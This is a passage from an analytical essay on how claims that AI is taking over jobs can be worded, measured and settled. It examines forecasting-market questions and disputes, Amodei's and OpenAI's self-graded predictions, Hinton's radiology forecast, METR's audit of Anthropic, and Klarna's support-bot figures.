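
| Evidence | Can settle | Can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure score | Which occupations a named rater considers more open to AI | How much of the work AI does, or when it will |
| AI provider's usage logs | Which tasks its customers do with its AI | What share of all such work AI does |
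| Test of finished work | Whether AI met a set standard on specified projects | Whether employers will hand the work over |
| Official employment figures | Whether an occupation grew or shrank | Whether AI was the reason |
| Audit of a company's records | How much of that company's work AI did | Whether AI could do the same elsewhere |

An exposure score is useful for deciding which functions to test and audit first, but it can't determine whether AI could run a company's support desk or whether it already does.

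Asking forecasters about both ability and use, for the same company and tasks, would do the most to narrow the disagreement. For example, they could estimate the chance that AI will match the company's experienced staff in a blind test by the end of 2028, and the chance that it will close 80% of the company's support requests without an employee by the end of 2030. They would also estimate the chance that AI will reach the 80% level if it passes the test.

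The last estimate matters because the same forecast about use can hide opposite views. Suppose the company will hand over the work only if AI passes. One forecaster thinks AI has a 90% chance of passing but that the company would then hand over the work only 30% of the time. Another puts the chance of passing at 30% and of a handover after that at 90%. Both arrive at the same probability:

0.9 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%.

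If AI passes the test in 2028, the first forecaster should move to 30% and the second to 90%. They would still disagree about how likely the company is to use AI for the job, with two years left to find out whether it does.

The company might also hand over its support desk to AI that failed the test, because the AI is cheap and the managers will accept worse service. The answer to the ability question would then be "no" and the answer to the use question "yes". People could still argue about whether to call that a takeover, but they would agree on what the AI did.

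## How forecasting sites have worded and settled such questions

People have bet on questions about AI and jobs for years, and those questions show which wordings work. Manifold has a wide variety because anyone can write one. Traders there bet play money, and the person who wrote a question normally decides the answer.

Many of the questions count jobs. *Will Automation by AI Cut Computer Programmer Jobs at least 25%* has a deadline of 2032, and Manifold's *How many of these jobs will have a 15% or more drop* covers a list of occupations up to 2031. ShuckleLord's *Will there be more software developers employed in the United States* compares June 2026 with June 2025. Metaculus, on its Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, asks for the percentage change in the number of developers since 2025. Two other Manifold questions, *Will the unemployment rate for software engineers exceed 6%* and *In what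 year will AI take 90% of human jobs?*, rely on unemployment.

Other questions are about the work itself. Manifold's *First jobs to be replaced by AI?* and *Will AI automate all remote jobs* ask how much of the work AI does, as does a market on AI-generated code in Accrue's *Richard Branman*, a listing of one author's questions. Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* and *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* are about AI's ability to do the work.

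Two Metaculus questions depend on what coders report: *What percentage of developers in 2026 will believe that AI will eventually* replace them, and *How many hours a week will coders report using GPT-X Codex* (2021). For comparison, the last row of the table is a Polymarket contract, described in Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution*, on whether Andy Byron would stop being chief executive of the software company Astronomer.

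| Subject | Measure | Threshold | Source | Resolver | Outcome or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First jobs replaced | Task share | 60% of filled US roles | Government data or two industry surveys | Manifold author | Deadlines from 2028 to 2040 |
| All remote jobs | Task share and ability | 100% | None named | Manifold author | January 1, 2027 |
| AI-generated code at a big tech company other than Anthropic | Task share | 98% | A company's report | Manifold author | Closed with "yes" at 4% |
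| Computer programmers | Headcount, with AI as the cause | Down 25% from 2022 | Official data, plus sources on the cause | Manifold author | January 1, 2032 |
| A list of occupations | Headcount, "plausibly attributable to AI" | Down 15% | Statistics that the author may change | Manifold author | 2031 |
| Developers, June 2026 against June 2025 | Headcount | Any rise | Annual or monthly official survey | ShuckleLord | Still open in May 2026 |
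| Developers since 2025 | Headcount | None (asks for a percentage) | Annual official survey | Metaculus staff | Forecasts run to 2035 |
| Software engineers out of work | Unemployment rate | Above 6% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Manifold author | No, December 26, 2025 |
| 90% of human jobs | Unemployment or participation | 90% unemployed, or participation down 90% | Official US statistics | Manifold author | Runs to 2100 |
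| Entry-level AI coders | Ability | A new graduate's full routine | None named | Manifold author | No, January 6, 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Ability | 80% of projects | Official leaderboard | Manifold author | End of 2030 |
| Developers who expect AI to replace them | Opinion | None (asks for a percentage) | Developers' answers | Metaculus staff | Estimate of 17.8% |
| Coders' weekly hours with AI tools | Self-reported use | None (asks for hours) | One economist's Twitter poll | Metaculus staff | Scheduled for February 1, 2026 |
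| Astronomer's chief executive | One person leaving one job | Not applicable | Company statement | Polymarket token holders | Condition met July 19, 2025 |

### Criteria that miss the event

The question on the first jobs to be replaced has unusually careful rules, which define core duties, exclude jobs that AI only augments and give traders 14 days to dispute a proposed answer. Traders have given customer service representatives the highest probability of being replaced by 2028, at 42%.

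Its main test is still hard to apply. A job counts as replaced when AI performs the core duties, without direct human involvement, in at least 60% of "filled" US roles. But a filled role is normally one that a person holds. Suppose AI takes over the work of 90 people on a support desk of 100, and the company lets them go and keeps the other 10 for difficult cases. None of the 10 filled roles is automated, so the share is zero. The rules for edge cases give the opposite answer, because they depend on whether 60% of the original job's core functions have gone. They also depend on whether AI systems outnumber the people, but AI systems can't be counted the way staff can.

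The author will cancel any option for which no authoritative data exist. Such data could easily be missing, because someone would have to survey employers about roles that AI performs alone. Cancelling a market returns the bets, so 42% is the chance of a "yes" if the question settles. If traders put the chance of cancellation at 50%, their probability that the author will announce a "yes" would be 0.5 × 42% = 21%.

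The remote-jobs market's rules don't cover every outcome. A "yes" requires that AI systems have fully automated every remote job that doesn't legally need a person, and a "no" requires that at least one such job still need human involvement. Neither condition would hold if AI could do all of these jobs but some companies still employed people in them. A trader on Manifold raised this case, and someone also asked in the comments whether a "yes" needs all the listed conditions or only one.

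The programmer market's conditions for "yes" and "no" can both be met. For "yes", the number of programmers must fall by 25%, from 147,400 to about 110,600, and either the BLS or two credible outside sources must attribute the fall to AI. The answer is "no" if people primarily attribute the fall to something else. Two consultancies could attribute it to AI while the BLS attributed it to employers moving the work to other occupations. The BLS outlook quoted in the market already mentions both automation and developers doing programming tasks.

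The market on 90% of human jobs doesn't mention AI in its criteria, and it could settle as "no" even if nine in ten jobs disappeared. It requires the broad US unemployment rate to reach 90%, or the participation rate (the share of adults working or looking for work) to fall by 90% from 62.5%. The broad unemployment rate leaves out people who gave up looking more than a year ago. Suppose 62.5 of every 100 adults have jobs and 90% of them lose their jobs, so that 6.25 are still working and 56.25 are newly out of work. If half of those who lost their jobs keep looking and the other half gave up more than a year ago, the unemployment rate is 28.1 / 34.4 = 82%. The participation rate is 34.4%, a fall of 45%, so neither rate reaches its threshold.

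Other questions leave their main word undefined. Manifold's *will ai really take over jobs someday* requires AI to have "substantially displaced" workers in at least three major industries by the end of 2030. Manifold's *Which job category will be most replaced by AI* doesn't explain whether "most" means the largest number of workers or the largest percentage. An occupation of 10,000 that loses 90% of its workers loses 9,000, while one of 2 million that loses 5% loses 100,000. After traders complained about Manifold's *Could most developers stop coding in 24 months?*, its creator proposed that "could" meant developers would be more effective if they stopped writing code completely. Settling the question that way requires comparing developers with what they would have achieved otherwise, which nobody can look up.

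The Remote Labor Index question is the easiest to settle because the answer is on a public leaderboard. Like the others, it doesn't fix the conditions that affect the result, which here include the budget per project. It also can't stand in for a claim about customer support, because the index deliberately leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with clients, such as customer service and tutoring.

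### A survey that cannot answer the question

ShuckleLord's market began as a bet described in Wink (2025), *Will There Be More Software Developers in the U.S. Next Year?* The journalist Christopher Wink bet yes and the investor Brian Brackeen bet no, with the loser to queue for a cheesesteak in Philadelphia. They named no data source, and "next year" could have meant one month's figure, an average or the latest figure on the day.

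Under ShuckleLord's criteria, the market settles as "yes" if more people worked as software developers in the United States in June 2026 than in June 2025. The figures come from one of two official surveys, the annual OEWS or, preferably, the monthly Current Population Survey. Betting closes on May 31, 2026, just before the measured month begins.

The annual survey has no figure for either June. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), published on May 15, 2026, gives estimates for May 2025, the month before the comparison starts. Those were the newest estimates available when betting was due to close.

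Waiting for the next edition would help little, because each estimate pools six rounds of responses collected over three years. The May 2025 figures include responses from as far back as November 2022. If the BLS uses the same method for May 2026, it will reuse four of the six rounds, so a sudden drop in hiring would show up slowly. *OEWS Wages*, guidance from California's employment department, warns that the survey is less useful for comparing points in time. The survey suits Metaculus' forecasts for 2030 and 2035 much better, because by then none of the responses will overlap with those for 2025.

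The monthly survey covers the right months but reaches few developers. If it includes 50,000 employed people and 1.4% of them are developers, it reaches about 700 developers. Chance alone would typically move that count by about 4% (1/√700), and the typical error in the difference between two separate samples would be about 5%. If the true number of developers rose by 3%, the survey would show a fall more than one time in four.

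The two surveys could also give different results because the annual one counts only employees, while the monthly one includes the self-employed. If companies replaced staff developers with freelancers, the annual count would fall but the monthly count might not. Forecasters on Metaculus mention a rise in self-employment as a reason to expect a lower official figure.

In May 2026 the market was still open, and traders gave "yes" a 69% chance. TPRI (2026), a technology policy research group at Boston University, found that the number of employed developers had continued to rise, which supports Wink's side. In *Who are entrepreneurs enemies?*, Wink (2026) promised his conference audience the answer that morning, but the published speech doesn't say who won. ShuckleLord's rules use the most recent data if June figures are missing, so the answer could depend on when the author settles the market.

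The market on software engineers' unemployment had a similar fault. Its source was the BLS, which counts "software developers" and has no separate category for software engineers. A commenter posted a report by Anthropic's Claude that used the rate for all computer and mathematical occupations, 3.9%. The author settled the market as "no" on December 26, 2025. The choice of category probably didn't matter because 3.9% is so far below the 6% threshold, though it would have mattered if the rate had been 5.8%.

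### The dispute over entry-level AI coders

The entry-level coder question, written under the name vluzko, described an AI that takes coding tasks in plain language, such as an email or a specification, and carries out the full routine of someone "just out of undergrad". It copies the code, edits it, writes tests, submits the changes for review and discusses them with managers. The question allowed extra software to support the AI and set no standard for how well it had to do any of this.

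Traders noticed the omission early. One said that somebody could probably build a poor version with existing tools and asked how good the AI had to be. The author answered "As well as an entry-level coder", and added that the most straightforward route to a "yes" would be for tech companies to start using AI for such work. Neither the standard of ability nor the test of use went into the criteria.

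In early 2025 a trader called IsaacKing asked again, arguing that existing AIs could already do the steps, just not very well. The author replied that "existing AIs cannot already replace entry-level coders". The reply was about the models of the day, but on March 4, 2025, Manifold's AI-written summary of it appeared in the criteria as a rule. The rule excluded "current generation models available at the time of resolution" and required something beyond what current systems could achieve. Read literally, it meant that no AI could ever qualify, because any AI that exists when the market settles is available at that time.

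The author settled the market as "no" on January 6, 2026, writing that it felt "incredibly close". The author based the decision on personal experience, having not found it useful to give Claude Code as much work as a junior developer would get and then only review the results.

A trader called AdamK objected that this standard differed from the written one. He argued that the criteria didn't require the author to find the AI useful, and that "just out of undergrad" implied an ordinary new graduate, not an excellent one. He had also put the question to the research tools of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three answers were that Claude Opus 4.5 with the right software met the criteria, though Google's answer was hedged. He thought there should have been a discussion before the market settled.

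The author conceded that the question might not have conveyed the intended standard, indifference between an AI and a new entry-level coder, but added that traders had had almost four years to ask for clarification. The author also argued that discussion was unnecessary when the decision and the market strongly agreed, because "the market already represents the consensus". AdamK answered that applying the criteria was the author's job, and that he would have spoken up sooner if he had known which way the author was leaning.

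The market price had not always favored "no". After the criteria changed in March 2025, Manifold showed it at 72% at one point and 67% at another. By the time the market settled, the author was asking why the low price had never made AdamK wonder. Even a price near zero would only weakly support the decision, because traders make money by predicting what the author will decide. Someone who believed AI met the written criteria but expected a "no" should have bet on "no". The author's comments therefore influenced the price that the author later cited as independent agreement.

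IsaacKing cited an actual task as evidence. He had spent more than $200 trying to get Claude to complete a software project that, he said, anyone he would want to hire could do easily. He and AdamK disagreed about what computer science graduates could do at least as much as about what the AI could do. AdamK asked how many 2019 graduates who found engineering jobs could have finished the project in under 80 hours with the same amount of feedback, and thought 80% was a very generous upper limit.

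AdamK was right that the stated reason for the "no" didn't appear in the criteria. But his own reading included no standard of quality, so an AI that performed every step badly would have passed years earlier. The author had given one in the comments, but no way to measure whether the AI met it.

### Authors, staff, token holders and AI as resolvers

Question writers know what they meant, which helps them settle cases they didn't foresee, but they can also change the criteria. The creator of the 15% market could adjust the jobs or the statistics for three months, and make other changes for up to a year if something important came up. Its creator's LessWrong post of the same name, *How many of these jobs will have a 15% or more drop*, proposed adjusting the criteria after a war or similar shock and dropping occupations hit by their own crisis, such as a ban on motor vehicles. These changes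 might improve the final answer, but they leave early traders unsure what they are betting on. The creator promised not to bet, which removes one conflict of interest.

Staff settle questions on Metaculus and Kalshi, and they are less likely than an author to defend a meaning that the wording doesn't state. They also need answers they can find quickly, and Metaculus' fifteen-minute limit rules out auditing a company's invoices or support requests. This favours headcount, because governments already count it.

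Some questions are quick to settle only if a particular source becomes available. In 2021, Metaculus opened its question about coders' use of AI tools, to be settled by a Twitter poll that the economist Robin Hanson would run in 2026. The 49 forecasters gave a median of 4.2 hours a week. Staff could settle the question in a minute if Hanson ran the poll, but had no obvious substitute if he didn't. Forecasters on the question about developers' beliefs list the word "eventually" as a source of uncertainty, because a developer who expects replacement in 2100 could answer either way.

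Polymarket's token vote can produce a large majority for a disputed reading. Traders bet $242 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that in each of three votes, about 93% of the voting power went to the view that he hadn't. Voters are penalized for siding with the minority, which gives them a reason to vote as they expect others to, so these majorities don't show that the wording was clear.

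The contract on Astronomer's chief executive shows how premature proposals can delay settlement. People proposed a "yes" twice on July 18, and others disputed it both times as too early. The company confirmed his resignation the next day, but token holders judge a proposal by what was known when someone submitted it, and nobody could submit a new "yes" until the earlier disputes had cleared. A contract on whether AI had taken over a company's support desk would probably attract more premature proposals, because no single announcement would settle the matter as a resignation does.

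AI systems increasingly help settle forecasting questions, and the coder market shows two of the risks. Manifold's automatic summary changed the meaning of an author's remark, and the three research tools gave answers that supported a trader who had written the prompt and described the setup to be judged. Those answers might have been stronger evidence if the author and the objector had agreed on the prompt beforehand, but they would still have left open how good a new graduate is.

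Formal disputes are rare overall. Traders challenged only about 1,640 of the more than half a million Polymarket contracts that Mahrous and Di Pietro studied, and Bosse and colleagues' expert annulled only three questions in 100. Questions about AI and jobs are probably disputed and annulled more often, since several name no source or rely on surveys that may never appear. *It's Not on the House*, an article by the law firm Steptoe on a disputed bet about the rapper Cardi B, points out that traders bet against one another, so unclear terms will always leave somebody feeling wronged.

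### Faults that better wording would cure

Better wording would have prevented most of the trouble in the coder market. The author could have promised to choose 30 tasks that newly hired graduates had completed at a named open-source project, and to give the same tasks to an AI with at most three rounds of comments. The project's maintainers would accept or reject both sets of work without knowing which was which. The market would settle as "yes" if they accepted at least as many of the AI's changes as the graduates'. AdamK and the author would then have agreed on the standard, though they might still have disagreed about the result. However, few maintainers would review 60 pieces of work to settle a play-money bet.

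Gaps and overlaps between "yes" and "no" are easier to fix. The question's author can define "yes" and count everything else as "no", apart from a short list of reasons to cancel the question. The author can also prevent disputes about late changes by finalizing the criteria before betting opens and approving any summary that the site's software adds.

Changing the date alone would fix ShuckleLord's source problem. A workable question would be whether the first OEWS estimate of software developers for May 2030 will be higher than the published estimate for May 2025. Wink and Brackeen wanted a one-year answer, but no official survey measures a small change over a single year precisely enough to give one.

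Questions about causes are harder to fix with better wording. The programmer market's author could specify which sources must blame AI, which would make the answer easier to find. But those sources could still be wrong, because they would have to separate the effect of AI from those of outsourcing, new job titles and a weak economy. Dropping the condition about AI would leave a clear question about headcount, but it would no longer be about AI.

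Careful wording can't make up for data that nobody collects. To settle the market on the first jobs to be replaced, someone will have to measure in 2028 how much of customer service representatives' work AI does without people. An annual survey of support desks that asks the same questions each year would have to start before then.

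## Predictions graded by the people who made them

Forecasting sites set rules for judging a prediction before anyone bets, though the rules may be bad. An executive who predicts in an interview what AI will do usually sets no such rules, and may be the first to announce that the prediction came true. Two leading AI companies have done this with predictions about their own staff's work, and they also held most of the evidence for judging them.

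### "90 percent of the code"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his best-known forecast in March 2025, in reply to a question about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He thought the world was three to six months from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that within twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. Programmers would still have to specify what an app should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. As long as people kept those tasks, he expected AI to make them more productive. He thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too, but gave no date.

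The deadline was therefore September 2025, but "the code" could mean all the code in the world, the code professional developers write, or Anthropic's own code. "Writing" could cover only the lines engineers merge into a shared codebase, or also scripts that someone runs once and deletes.

Journalists chose the broad readings. Fortune (2025) reported that AI would write 90% of "all the code produced" and that this could eliminate thousands of software development jobs. Entrepreneur reported that AI would write every line within a year, omitting Amodei's "may".

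In September 2025, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought his forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did "on many teams", but not uniformly. Several articles reported the "absolutely true" answer without this qualification.

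Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, checked the claim a little over seven months after the forecast, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but nearer 50% across the company. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts run once. He relied on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees, so his 50% figure is an informed estimate rather than a count.

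Greenblatt had to write the resolution criteria himself, after the deadline. He counted the kinds of code that Anthropic's employees write or might have written, probably measured by what they commit to the company's repositories. He included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, provided people sometimes write that kind of code, but left out code that AI generates during its own training. He also assumed that the forecast was only about Anthropic, which he called charitable. If Amodei meant all professional software engineering, Greenblatt thought the prediction looked substantially worse.

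Greenblatt also estimated how wrong the forecast was. If "three to six months" means that Amodei's best guess was about four and a half months, he gave roughly a 65% chance of the prediction coming true within six. That forecast earns a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Greenblatt guesses that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit on the logarithmic score. A one-bit lead means giving twice the probability to what actually happened, or about 70% to Amodei's 35%. But Greenblatt hadn't published a probability beforehand, so he was grading himself from memory too.

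### What the 2026 figures add

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has since reported that Claude's company-wide share of merged code was more than 80% as of May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. The share had been in the low single digits before the company launched its coding tool in February 2025. Greenblatt had expected it to reach 90% between nine and fifteen months after the forecast, and "more than 80%" doesn't show whether he was right.

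The figures support a reasonable defence of Amodei. He was right about the direction and wrong about the date by perhaps a year, and many programmers at the time would have found 80% absurd. He never predicted that programmers would lose their jobs by September 2025, and Greenblatt agrees that people often misinterpret him. The defence doesn't cover his phrase "absolutely true", because he partly withdrew it moments later without correcting the record.

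| Reading of the forecast | Evidence | Verdict at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% on a minority of teams in October 2025 | Roughly true |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Probably nearer 90% than 50% | Possibly true, but nobody published a count |
| All merged code at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025 | False |
| All professional software | Behind Anthropic, in Greenblatt's judgement | False |

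Even a true 90% would say less about the engineers' work than it seems to, because the total has grown. Anthropic reports that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If s is Claude's share of the lines, then

Lines written by people, compared with 2024 = 8 × (1 − s).

If total output is eight times what it was and Claude writes 80% of the lines, people are still writing 1.6 times as many lines as before. They write the same number as before if Claude's share is 87.5%, and 40% as many if it is 95%. Anthropic's engineers probably write much less code than in 2024, and one reports having written none for about five months. But the evidence for this is the engineers' own accounts of their work, and the 80% figure alone would not establish it.

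Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that engineers who had AI write 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A reader objected that developers are responsible for the code they merge, so such a small gain would mean that quality had collapsed.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out the gain from the eightfold rise. He used a standard economic formula in which research output depends on both code and everything else a researcher does:

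Gain in output = M^β

Here M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the gain is about 2.8 times. This estimate barely changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. It changes more if the new code is worth less than the old. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and dividing M by 1.8 lowers the gain to roughly 2. Kwa also worries about code that people would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's unfinished tasks. He estimates a gain of about 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

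### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an internal goal of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026", running on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI did not at first define such an intern. Altman also aimed for a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and warned that the company might totally fail to achieve this.

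On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The technology site Gear Live (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, measured the result and published its own grade.

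Part of the definition was already public in March, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the September goal as handling tasks that would take a person a few days. But the article called the intern "autonomous", whereas the September definition has it working under human direction.

Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day. By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, or $600,000 a year, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a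 day for the top researchers. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run its own models, not these list prices, so the bills show that staff find agents useful but not that the agents are worth a second salary.

The most quoted figure is that OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This measures how long agents ran, though Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that it may sound like three extra researchers for each person. If four agents each spend eight hours on the same bug and one fixes it, they log four workdays for one repair. A better model that fixed the bug in two hours would log less time.

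Success rates come closer to the definition. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long each would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI's follow-up report in November counted only tasks that agents finished without help:

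| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A task of "a few days" is longer than any of these. If success keeps falling at the same rate each time the length doubles, agents would finish about 20% of three-day tasks alone. That extrapolation is crude, and the definition allows for human direction, so a low figure wouldn't contradict OpenAI's announcement. The definition also sets no minimum success rate, so a system that succeeds once in five attempts "can" carry out the task, as can one that almost never fails.

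The rising rates may also overstate how much the agents improved, because researchers changed what they delegated. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a team gave agents equal numbers of these tasks, the overall success rate would be 52%. If the team switched to four monitoring tasks for each coding task, the rate would rise to 68% with no change in the AI.

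### The case for OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's definition is close to what people mean by an intern. Human interns work on well-defined tasks, need direction and often need help partway through. OpenAI hasn't published how often its human interns finish a day-long task without anyone stepping in, so 35% could be poor or quite good.

OpenAI also published facts that weaken its own claim. It reported the interventions, noted that agents do very little high-level planning, and warned that the pace of research probably won't keep up with its usage figures. Other evidence comes from whether researchers ask colleagues or agents for help, so it doesn't depend on an AI judge. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help colleagues with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in a main internal channel for technical help,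 which is further evidence that they find the agents useful.

But "intern" also suggests someone who could replace a person, and the evidence for that is weaker. For its November report, OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up to have the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40%, which is a large share but far from the whole team described in the "automated coder" definition. Staff whom OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

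| Reading of "research intern" | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Can do some well-defined tasks of a few days, with direction | Probably met by September 2026 |
| Finishes most day-long tasks without help | Not met in October 2026 (35%) |
| Could replace the people who do this work | Unknown, since OpenAI published no such test |
| Contributes research ideas | Beginning to by November 2026 |

So OpenAI met its published definition, as far as outsiders can tell, but the definition is the easiest of the four readings.

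### Hinton and the radiologists

The standard cautionary example of such predictions dates from 2016. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that year that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, a period that ended in 2026.

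Hinton had combined a forecast about ability with advice about headcount. The ability forecast was partly right. In 2020, Google researchers reported a system that beat radiologists at finding breast cancer in a test on mammograms. By 2025, US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, but most look for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything that might be on the scan. AI use grew more slowly. In a 2024 survey by European radiologists, about 48% of respondents used AI, up from 20% in 2018.

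The advice was wrong. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology posts that year, 4% more than in 2024. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, about 48% higher than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, told the New York Times that its radiology staff had grown 55% since 2016, to more than 400. A doctor who began specialist training in 2016 would have qualified around 2021, when there was a shortage of radiologists.

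One reason is that radiologists do much more than read scans. A study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work, the other 64% would remain, and hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once the number of scans rose by 56% (1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56).

Hinton also graded his own prediction. He told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Amodei made much the same defence. The difference is that others could check Hinton's claim without his help, because training posts, salaries and cleared products are all on public record.

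### How a company could make its own figures credible

No public record shows who wrote the code at Anthropic or how often OpenAI's agents finish a task. Even Greenblatt, who knows people at Anthropic, could only estimate. As with task share, the best evidence is usually in the company's own logs. Greenblatt would believe a precise figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, because system cards go through more safeguards than interviews do.

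A company has to define its measure before seeing the data, because otherwise it can choose a flattering one without reporting anything false. Even careful companies measure such different things that outsiders can't compare their results. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. Anthropic also reported a 76% success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks in May, as judged by another copy of Claude. Neither figure is comparable to OpenAI's 35%.

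Publishing the method lets outsiders find faults that the company missed or ignored. When Anthropic reported that its research staff felt about four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model, Redwood Research asked, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, for the wording of the question and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, criticised its staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. But publishing the method doesn't make a study independent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Shift to Agentic AI* how they analysed the use of OpenAI's Codex, but most of them work for OpenAI, and two of the academics among them were its paid contractors.

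Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders check its data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing the company's internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The 1.9 figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models.

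The check gave the public a fuller account of Anthropic's estimate. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

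Anthropic gave METR access on the condition that it could redact anything that wasn't already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but METR didn't make the prediction.

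OpenAI could do better with its next deadline, March 2028, by publishing now what an "automated AI researcher" must do and what score counts as a pass. An outside auditor could then run a blind comparison, like the one for support requests, on a random sample of the projects that OpenAI's staff finished in 2027. The judges should not work for OpenAI. The auditor could keep the projects confidential and publish only the success rates of the AI and the staff.

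## Customer support under each measure

Companies say that AI has taken over customer support more often than any other job function, and some of their claims are now old enough to check. Most of the figures come from companies describing their own staff or selling the software, and each company published the measure that suited it.

### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. *Klarna*, a customer story by OpenAI, which supplied the AI, reports that the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's support chats. It also reports that customers rated the assistant as highly as human agents, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million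 to its profit that year.

Klarna got the figure of 700 by converting chats into staff time, and OpenAI doesn't explain the method. Some readers took 700 as a number of jobs, and *Klarna's AI bot is doing the work of 700 employees* (Davies, 2024) asked what would happen to them. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, the figure implies about 2.9 minutes of an agent's time per chat. At 11 minutes per chat, the same chats would have needed more than 2,600 agents. The figure of 700 makes sense if agents handled several chats at once, or if the 11 minutes included waiting.

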